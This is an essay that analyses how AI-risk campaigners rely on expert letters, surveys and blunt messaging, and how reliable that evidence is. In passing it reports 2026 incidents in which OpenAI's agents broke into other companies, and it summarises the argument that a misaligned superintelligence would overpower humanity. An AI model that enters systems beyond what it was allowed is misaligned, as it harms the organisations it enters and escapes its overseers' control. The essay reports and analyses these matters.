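When Anthropic's tests could no longer show whether a model could replace a junior researcher, the company asked 16 employees what they thought. Campaigners rely on expert opinion in a similar way. Legislators and voters can't check for themselves whether people could control a superintelligence, and there is little direct evidence to show them, so campaigners name and count the scientists who are worried.

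Relying on experts makes sense when they know more about the question than other people, mean what they say, and did not all get their opinion from the same place. With AI, each of these conditions is in some doubt. A scientist who can build a language model may not know how to estimate the chance of human extinction. Some of the best-known people who warn about AI also sell it, and many of the others read the same forums and work with one another.

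### The wording of four letters

The four best-known open letters differ in how much a person has to believe before signing.

| Letter | What its signers ask for | What they can disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Which danger justifies the pause |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | The world makes the risk of extinction from AI a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | How big the risk is, how it would arise and what to do about it |
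| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | How soon superintelligence could arrive, which harm matters most and how to enforce a ban |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government supports international work on tools for slowing automated AI development | Whether anyone should ever slow down |

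The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) makes the most detailed demand. It asks laboratories to use a six-month pause to write safety rules that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It presents the dangers mostly as questions, such as whether we should let machines spread propaganda, take over fulfilling jobs or put our control of civilisation at risk. Someone who worried about only one of these could still sign. By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

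According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff drafted the letter with advice from Bengio, Russell and the heads of several campaign groups, and the other signers first saw it when asked to sign. The institute acknowledged that not all signers fully agreed with the letter, and that some early names were false because people had maliciously added them after it leaked.

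In *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signers to ask why they had signed, and 37 replied. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents shared a belief that AI was developing too fast and a wish to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. One thought the letter would give companies cover for being cautious. The sample is small and self-selected, but it shows that even experts who sign a precise demand may not support it.

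The Center for AI Safety avoided this problem two months later by asking people to sign a single 22-word sentence. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that it was short so that experts who disagreed on specifics could unite behind it. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders of Meta had signed. The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

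A signature on that sentence is fairly good evidence that the signer takes extinction seriously, since the sentence is about nothing else. But readers can't tell from it whether the signer puts the risk at 1% or 50%. According to the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the aim is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts are concerned. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and also knows that the others know it. An expert who has kept quiet for fear of looking foolish can then speak up, even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

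The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* drew a much wider range of people. It has collected 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Its preamble lists concerns from economic obsolescence to extinction, so signers could want the same ban for different reasons. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and two evangelical leaders. Bannon's signature is evidence that a ban appeals to people who agree on little else, which matters to politicians who need votes, but it is not evidence that superintelligence would escape control. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed in 2023, did not sign this time.

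Hardin quotes Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, as saying at the launch that "experts want to ban it". The signatures show that some eminent experts want a ban, but not what experts in general want, because nobody knows how many would have refused to sign. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* relies less on expertise. Organisations such as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it, and they can speak for their members without knowing how to build an AI system.

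"Pacing the Frontier" has the most expert signers and the most cautious request. The letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, refers to "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and says society "may need the option to buy time". The copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on launch day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes 70 public comments that show how much the signers disagree. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google fears that a careless slowdown could do more harm than good, and signed so that somebody would plan a slowdown properly.

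Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter plays down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once. A joint statement that opened by praising the better commutes would look bad, he said. He also suspects that the phrase "address emerging risks" lets the public think of models that break into companies, while signers think of machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is as ambiguous as possible, but thinks this was the right choice because a blunter letter would have had fewer and less important signers.

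Both are partly right. The letter describes the danger vaguely, so it is poor evidence of what its signers expect to happen. But its request is clear, so it is good evidence that many people who build AI want governments to prepare. The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which signers made up 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The other employees may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never heard of the letter. Nearly a quarter of the launch-day signers withheld their names.

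### Asking the whole field

A survey can include people who would never sign a letter. The best known is by AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. In October 2023 it wrote to researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those it contacted. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues registered their analysis in advance, so they could not choose a method to suit the results (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

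One group of 1,321 respondents estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. Another group gave a median of 10% for the same outcome resulting from a human inability to control advanced AI. The second median should not be higher than the first, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause this outcome. People may find a disaster more likely when the question suggests how it could happen.

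Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of AI progress. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when all human occupations would become fully automatable. The first group gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the second by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that could do every task better than a person could presumably do every job. Campaigners who quote the 5% and sceptics who quote 2116 are each choosing one of several wordings.

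Critics of the survey have focused on who replied. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, mention the criticism that non-respondents may hold different views. AI Impacts answers in its *FAQ* that its invitation did not reveal the topic and that it paid respondents and sent many reminders. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about characteristics such as seniority, but nobody can compare respondents' opinions with those of non-respondents. An earlier survey, *Forecasting AI Progress (2022)*, found that its respondents had less influential publication records than non-respondents and more often worked at universities.

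Roughly 40% of the AI Impacts respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If researchers this worried were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be 25%, and if they were three times as likely, it would be 18%. One participant in an online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* thought even a twofold difference would be surprising, because the invitation presented the survey as being about progress in AI. Even 18% of the field would be a large number of specialists, so the survey is decent evidence that concern in 2023 was not confined to a few activists, though it is weak evidence of how likely extinction is.

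People who choose to attend an event about the danger are a very different sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* reports how a Harvard audience answered nearly the same extinction question before such an event started. Their median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median.

Later surveys have asked researchers different questions. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies. Of those who replied, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Respondents tended to see AI either as a tool that people can switch off or as an agent that will develop drives of its own. The least worried knew the least about AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% knew little or nothing about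 "instrumental convergence", the power-seeking argument that Thorstad criticised.

Field suggests that better explanations would make more experts take the risk seriously. They might, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it and learn such terms. Experts who don't know the terms aren't necessarily wrong about the risk. Most of the safety researchers in his sample also came from a single fellowship programme, in which Field took part, so they may have learned the vocabulary from the same teachers.

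In a British survey described in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. More mentioned the control of future systems. This is consistent with the earlier survey, since a person can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misuse next year. But it suggests that researchers think of extinction far more often when a questionnaire mentions it. None of these later surveys repeated the 2023 questions with a comparable group, so they can't show whether researchers have become more worried since then.

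### Advocates and honest brokers

Experts can also help the public without advocating a policy. In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished the issue advocate, who uses expertise to argue for a particular choice, from the honest broker, who sets out the available choices and leaves others to decide. He considered both roles legitimate and mainly objected to "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as if it followed from the science.

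Pielke illustrated the difference with a tornado and with abortion. When a tornado approaches, everyone in the room wants to survive, so knowing its path is almost enough for them to decide what to do. People who disagree about abortion want different things, and more biology will not settle their disagreement. Many campaigners see superintelligence as a threat like the tornado. The comparison would hold if everyone expected superintelligence to kill them, because hardly anyone would need persuading to stop it. But someone with an incurable illness and someone with young children could accept the same estimate of the risk and still want different policies. An expert who tells them that the science requires a pause has made part of the policy choice for them.

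The *International AI Safety Report*, commissioned by governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, is meant to keep scientific assessment separate from policy advice. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content, which includes no policy recommendations. The UN General Assembly set up a similar scientific panel in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and their annual report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Secretary-General António Guterres, who is not bound by that restriction, tells governments not to wait.

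The safety report and the open letters can be treated separately even when the same person is involved in both. Bengio chairs the report, and he signed the 2023 letters and the 2025 call for a prohibition. A suspicious reader might wonder whether his advocacy influenced his work as chair. The report's best protection is that opponents of restrictions, including Narayanan, also worked on it and could object to a one-sided summary. An open letter lacks this protection because people who disagree with it don't sign.

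Neutral reports also have limits. The governments that commissioned the safety report confined it to the capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI, so it does not weigh those risks against the cures that a delay might prevent. In that respect it falls short of Pielke's honest broker, who would compare whole policies. It is also slow to cover new events. The 2026 edition appeared in February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. A legislator who has read it still needs an advocate to propose a law.

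### When the people who warn are also selling

Courts tend to believe people who testify against their own interest, and company chiefs who call their own product dangerous seem to be doing that. But they may also gain from the rules they ask for, and saying that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, whose main requirements exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important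 customers.

The exemption is a good answer where small companies are concerned, but it does not cover Anthropic's larger rivals or developers who release open models that compete with Anthropic's. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic denies ever having advocated a ban on open models, but that Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model on the answers of a better one. Such a crackdown might keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands, but it would also protect Anthropic's lead. A limit on the speed of development likewise gives society more time and makes the leading company harder to overtake. We therefore can't tell from the content of such proposals which motive is behind them.

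The companies' actions are somewhat better evidence. *The Economics of p(doom) (2025)* observes that Altman, Amodei and Musk have spoken of a 10–25% risk of catastrophe, yet have kept their companies on "unabated AI development". They may not believe the numbers, or they may believe that others would build the same systems without them. After the security incidents of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated, although both were reportedly working on more powerful models. Altman, who had long favoured rapid progress, called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios. Pausing a training run costs money, so it is a more convincing sign of concern than a speech, but a company would also pause briefly after an embarrassing incident to protect its reputation.

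In the digital rights group Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026), its director, Evan Greer, writes of AI company chiefs that "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should believe them about the danger. She wants Congress to listen to independent experts and affected communities, and to pass strict rules that don't undermine open models or entrench the largest companies.

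That position is less contradictory than it sounds, because a town can believe a factory owner who says his chemicals are toxic without letting him write the safety code. But if nothing the chiefs say is trustworthy, their warnings can't be the reason for believing in the danger. Greer then needs other evidence, and some exists. The companies whose systems OpenAI's agents entered didn't need to trust Altman to know that something had happened, and METR's reviewers examined Anthropic's internal evidence for themselves. The chiefs' motives matter most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as how close a company is to superintelligence or how likely its chief thinks a catastrophe is.

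Employees have mixed motives too. Many own shares that would lose value if AI development slowed sharply, which makes their signatures more credible. But the July letter asks for a means of slowing every company together, so nobody's employer would fall behind. Resigning is a greater sacrifice than signing, and Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic caused such alarm in September, had also signed the letter in July.

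### How many separate opinions

Anthropic's large share of the signatures may partly reflect whom it hires, and not just what its staff have seen inside the company. Anthropic presents itself as the careful one, so people who already worry about AI may be more likely to work there.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into a single community that both produces knowledge and recruits members. They describe four ways it does this: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read about the danger on a forum, get advice from the community on how to work on it, and write a paper that cites the community's forecasts. Members go on to jobs in companies, universities and policy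 organisations, so their agreement can look like agreement between separate institutions.

Narayanan and Kapoor make this point more harshly in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They describe an echo chamber in which stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They also argue that averaging many forecasts does not help if most forecasters share the same bias.

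Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, their estimates are equally reliable, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With 1,224 signers and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to about 10 people. With a correlation of 0.01 it is about 93. At the higher correlation, 100 signers would already be worth about 9, so the next 1,100 add almost nothing. Nobody has measured ρ for AI researchers, and a signature isn't a numerical estimate, but the formula shows why a long list of names can contain much less evidence than its length suggests.

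Shared training doesn't make people wrong. Climate scientists also attend the same conferences and read the same journals, but their claims can be tested against thermometer and satellite data. AI safety researchers have fewer such checks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Navaie judged the papers alone, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations, so researchers in the field seem better at admitting doubt than at having others check their work.

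The history of a person's opinion can also show how independent it is. Someone who took up AI research because they feared human extinction gives little new information by signing a letter about it. Hinton and Bengio spent decades developing neural networks before they became prominent critics of the race to build stronger ones. Because they had good reason to think well of their life's work, their change of mind is stronger evidence than two ordinary signatures. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for the same research, looked at much the same evidence and was not persuaded.

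## Speaking to the public without overstating

Experts who are worried about AI have to decide how much doubt to mention in public. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the same problem in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said that as a scientist he had to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat. But he also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which he said required public support and wide media coverage, and therefore frightening scenarios and little mention of doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind". He said each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and added, "I hope that means being both."

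Critics often leave out that last sentence, as the economist Julian Simon did when he quoted the passage in a physicists' newsletter. Simon (1996) wrote in *Resources and Population* that he knew of no evidence that false warnings of doom do more good than harm. He had also wrongly attributed to Schneider the statement that scientists "should consider stretching the truth", and he admitted the mistake only after the issue was in print. Schneider replied that he had been complaining about sound bites, not recommending exaggeration. The missing sentence changes the meaning of the passage, but it doesn't explain how anyone can leave out the doubts and still be honest.

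Schneider suggested using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. Yoshua Bengio's image of a race into fog does this well, because the driver may or may not be heading for a cliff. Schneider also advised scientists to publish at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the caveats. This works only if the short version fairly summarizes the longer ones, since most people will never read them.

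*Schneider ponders whether scientists should advocate public policy* (Greene, 2001) reports Schneider's three rules for scientists who campaign. They should learn what their own values are, with help from critical colleagues. They should give explicit probabilities and label speculation as speculation. They should not hype the danger, even though frightened people may be more likely to act. Schneider contrasted this approach with "courtroom epistemology", the attitude that it is not an advocate's job to make the opponent's case.

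### Keeping quiet

Schneider's critics accused him of exaggerating. People in the movement against AI risk have also accused one another of understating their views. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, objected to reasoning they had heard from many people worried about AI. These people thought it would be best to stop progress towards human-level AI, but that this was infeasible and that they would lose their credibility if they asked for it. They therefore campaigned for something milder and took care never to say anything false.

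Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because it predictably leads listeners to believe something false. Their main example was the if-then policies that AI companies were adopting at the time. They believed that many people who praised these policies in public thought in private that all such development should stop. As a result, people kept telling Leahy and Alfour that hardly anyone in AI safety wanted to stop. Each person who kept quiet made it harder for the next one to speak.

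One reader replied that campaigning for a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't hide her preference elsewhere. Another reader doubted that most of the accused wanted to stop, and feared that genuine disagreement would be treated as dishonesty.

The wage example is a good defence of compromise, but it doesn't cover every case. People understand that a campaigner for a $15 wage might like more. But when a safety researcher endorses a company's policy, the public may take this as an expert judgement that the policy makes development safe enough. A researcher who doesn't believe that can prevent the misunderstanding by saying that the policy is better than nothing but that she would prefer a halt.

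When Sam Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023, he said less about the risk of human extinction than he had before. He had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A senator read this out but then asked about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's much clearer one-sentence statement about extinction. Nothing in the Senate exchange was false, but a senator who relied on it would not have learned that extinction was among the outcomes Altman took seriously.

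An advocate who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% misleads people by saying that AI will kill everyone, and also by saying only that it will bring some challenges. Advocates may be tempted to exaggerate to a crowd and understate to a minister. They can check for this by asking whether both audiences would come away with roughly the same idea of what they believe.

### Speaking bluntly

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people who work on AI policy mostly understate the danger. In the institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity,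 and thought it could start within three years.

Soares had also advised the people drafting California's SB 1047 to say explicitly that AI threatens extinction. One of them later thought the bill might have passed if it had been slightly milder still. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He finds it understandable that politicians treated the bill as red tape for an ordinary industry, and he asks why people who really believed everyone was going to die would propose annual reports. He admits that the bill's failure is consistent with both explanations.

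Nate Soares bases his claim that bluntness works on the endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said there was no time. Famous people they emailed without an introduction rarely answered, and most elected officials declined to comment. The endorsements are a good result for a blunt book, but nobody sent a milder version to a similar group, so they don't show that bluntness helped.

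Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the problem as one sees it. A speaker can do this politely, and can tell a senator that he need not agree. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares approves of saying "I don't think humanity should be doing it" about the race to superintelligence. He disapproves of talking only about terrorists and bioweapons if the speaker's real worry is superintelligence. A reader noticed that his good examples mostly begin with "I", which leaves the listener free to disagree, while the bad ones begin with phrases such as "we can all agree".

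On this view, someone who puts the risk at 1% should say 1%. But Soares also advises people to present their concern as obvious and sensible, and several readers objected. One said he gets annoyed when people treat a contentious claim as if it were obvious to him. Soares answered that nobody should pretend to find something obvious.

He himself overstated expert agreement when he wrote that almost nobody who has studied the issue thinks the chance of disaster is really small. A reader replied that he had met educated sceptics who put it at 1% or less. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less.

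Campaigners now speak to a much wider audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that for about ten years, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take AI risk seriously. ControlAI has since begun paying popular video makers to talk about it. Its own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration received 1.6 million.

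Some people who share the fear of AI distrust this turn to the public. In an online debate about PauseAI, one critic worried that the movement would give up careful thinking in exchange for influence, and so be less likely to find the right policy. A defender answered that no political campaign had ever succeeded with nuanced arguments, and that an emotional mass movement for pandemic preparedness before Covid would probably have done a lot of good. That may be true, but the example relies on hindsight. If the pandemic had not come for another fifty years, the same movement would have looked like an overreaction. Campaigners have to choose a tone before they know which will happen.

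### Dropping the conditions

Most serious warnings about AI are conditional. PauseAI's flyer quotes a full sentence from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "If we pursue our current approach, then we will eventually lose control." Cutting the first half would turn a warning meant to change what developers do into a prediction that they can't avoid losing control.

Even careful work can leave out the condition attached to an estimate. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Soares surveyed an audience at the university in March 2026, before and after an event about the book. They asked people to estimate the probability that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad, assuming that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* includes this assumption in its abstract when describing the survey, but the next sentence reports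 a median of 70% for "the probability of existential risk from advanced AI" without it.

The difference can be large. Suppose an audience member thought there was a 50% chance that governments would step in, and that their intervention would lower the risk from 70% to 10%. Her overall estimate would be 40%, but she would correctly answer 70% if asked to assume no intervention. As with the asteroid that governments could deflect, the higher figure is the right one for deciding whether they should act, but it is 30 points too high as a prediction. A campaigner who drops the condition is therefore likely to mislead, even if the number comes from a real survey.

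### Quoting the most worried expert

Campaigners can also mislead by choosing whom to quote. The 2025 draft treaty cites Bengio's estimate of 20% and Dario Amodei's of 10–25%. Both are well above the 5% median in the largest survey of AI researchers.

When opinions vary this much, anyone can find an expert to suit. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more. If a journalist phoned ten such experts at random, the chance that at least one would give a figure that high is

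1 − 0.75^10 = 94%.

The chance that at least one would say 0.25% or less is also 94%. The journalist could then write either a frightening article or a reassuring one and quote an expert accurately in both. Reporting the median estimate with a range would be fairer. A single expert's view deserves more space if that person has seen evidence the others haven't, but the article should then include that evidence.

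The flyer does better than most on this point, since it names Yann LeCun as a dissenter. But it claims that "the CEOs of every major AI company" have warned of existential risk, citing the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. No leader of Meta signed that statement. "Most" would have been accurate and hardly less persuasive. Schneider praised the major scientific assessments of climate change because they rarely use words like "all" and "every", and a campaign could easily adopt that habit.

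Soares suggests asking a dismissive person what they know that Nobel laureates and the most cited researchers don't. This is a reasonable way to show that the worry isn't fringe. But a sceptic can ask what the campaigner knows that LeCun doesn't, and neither would learn anything about AI.

### Retreating to a milder claim

A speaker may campaign on a strong claim, defend only a weaker one when challenged, and return to the strong claim once the challenge has passed. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this move after the motte-and-bailey castle, whose owner lives in a pleasant courtyard (the bailey) and retreats to a tower on a mound (the motte) when attacked.

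The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a strong claim, and advocates can easily retreat to a milder one. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a 1% chance that the next decade will bring a technology humanity might not survive would justify urgent investigation and investment in precautions. Different people wrote the book and the essay, and each can be sincere. The problem arises when a campaigner tells a crowd that everyone will die, tells a sceptical journalist that even a 1% risk would be worth worrying about, and asks both to support the same ban.

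The mild claim supports fewer demands. In the earlier example of a delay that leads to 3 million deaths, a 1% risk of extinction justifies the delay if it removes a tenth of the risk, but not if it removes only a hundredth. A campaigner who falls back on 1% should therefore say which of her demands would still make sense at that level. Research and incident reporting probably would, but a worldwide halt lasting decades would need a separate argument.

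Soares dislikes the retreat for a different reason. He thinks people who say "even if you think the chance is very small" do a lot of damage when they believe the chance is large. One of his readers agreed that it backfires, because people are often told to worry about some remote danger with enormous consequences and learn to ignore such appeals. Judging from comments on sceptical blogs, the reader thought many people already believed the whole case for AI safety rested on tiny probabilities.

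The wording of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence lets advocates fall back on a weaker claim, since even its signatories disagree about whether it calls for a ban. Each signatory may be sincere, but a campaign can present the statement as a ban to rally supporters and as something more modest to reassure legislators. The campaign could prevent this by stating what evidence would end the prohibition.

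### Joining forces

A campaign grows faster if it admits people with other complaints about AI. In 2026 a founding director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. He saw a real danger that the group would simply become an anti-AI movement. When politicians or journalists bring up data centres, he and his colleagues try to stick to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction.

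PauseAI did not do this everywhere. Someone who marched with it and other groups in London in February 2026 had no objection to the alliance, but complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. She also disputed the organisers' account of the citizens' assembly after the march. They had written that people who came because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". She remembered people sitting at tables of about eight and listing their concerns, and she didn't think anyone changed their mind. Before the march, the groups behind it had already agreed to demand a pause. If she is right, the organisers overstated how far their own supporters agreed with them.

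A coalition doesn't have to mislead anyone. One defender of PauseAI suggested that its leaders could say openly that they care mostly about extinction but want to work with artists who have lost work to AI. The artists would then know what they were joining, but they should also know whether the policy would help them. A halt to training more powerful models would leave today's image generators in use, so illustrators who marched for a pause could get one and still have no commissions. A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents might serve parents worried about chatbots as well as people worried about extinction, if legislators wrote it to cover both.

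Another critic feared that a stronger political player would take over the public anger the campaign stirs up. He gave the example of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created to protect the public from railway companies, but which those companies may have ended up using against their competitors. AI companies might similarly turn a popular demand for control into a licensing body that they dominate. PauseAI's organisers reply that they have one clear demand, so supporters would notice if someone swapped it for another. That protection is weaker if half the supporters joined for other reasons.

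### "Everyone dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares don't hedge the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence. In the book, they add a second condition that the title leaves out, which is that the builders use methods and knowledge similar to today's. This condition matters because it allows for the possibility that a later generation could build superintelligence safely.

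Yudkowsky and Soares reason that developers can't choose exactly what goals an AI system ends up with, because they train it rather than design it piece by piece. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live. People would lose a conflict with it and get no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody can predict in detail how this would happen. They argue that the outcome can still be easy to predict, just as anyone can tell that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go.

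People know that ice melts in hot water because they have seen it many times, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. Near-certainty about disaster therefore has to come from argument, and it depends on how the steps combine. Suppose disaster requires four things to go wrong, each with a 90% chance given that the earlier ones did. The risk is then 0.9^4, or about 66%. To reach 95%, each step would need a probability of almost 99%. Suppose instead that survival requires four things to go right, each with an even chance given the earlier ones. The chance of survival is then only about 6%. Much of the disagreement over the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about which description fits. Yudkowsky and Soares think survival is the outcome that needs several things to go right, while a sceptic such as the philosopher David Thorstad thinks the case for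 disaster depends on a series of claims about AI's motives, one of which is weak.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) regard the book as the closest thing to a standard case for doom. They object that its title leads readers to expect evidence, but the book offers parables and analogies instead. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a commercial reason to reject the book's conclusion, but anyone can check their criticism by reading it. Even people on Soares's side may not accept the title's claim. One reader who strongly agreed with his call for plain speaking said he did not believe the claim, and would say only that there is a real threat and society should do more about it.

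The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is honest by Soares's standard because he and Yudkowsky believe it. Schneider's standard is harder to meet, because he wanted scientists to say which probabilities are subjective and what they are based on. A title has no room for that, so the book has to explain it. A campaigner who repeats the title but privately puts the risk at 20% fails both standards.

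### What the experiments found

Schneider's bind depends on people trusting a speaker less for admitting doubt. The psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Verbal statements of uncertainty caused most of the fall, and numerical ranges caused very little.

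Those figures describe facts that someone has at least tried to measure. The results are therefore encouraging for campaigners who quote measured quantities, such as how fast AI's abilities are growing, but they offer less guidance about p(doom), the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Experts' estimates of that probability range from far below 1% to nearly 100%, and a range that wide might well make people give up on the subject.

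In 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether scientists lose credibility when they advocate. They showed 1,235 Americans a post by a fictional climate scientist, in one of six versions that ranged from reporting a finding to endorsing a particular policy. He was about equally credible in five of them, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists in general did not differ significantly between the versions. So what a scientist advocates may matter more than whether she advocates at all, and nobody knows whether the public would react to a call for a ban on superintelligence more as participants did to the call for carbon limits or to the call for nuclear power. The participants saw a single post, so the experiment can't show how years of campaigning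 affect a scientist's reputation.

Critics of campaigns about extinction often say that they distract people from harms AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. They showed people headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater worry. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly concludes from other evidence that attention to immediate problems has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. But even if voters can worry about both, legislators have limited time and funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens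 to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

Kestin and Soares's survey gives some idea of how a blunt message affects a willing audience. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered the survey both times, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%.

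| Familiarity with the topic beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

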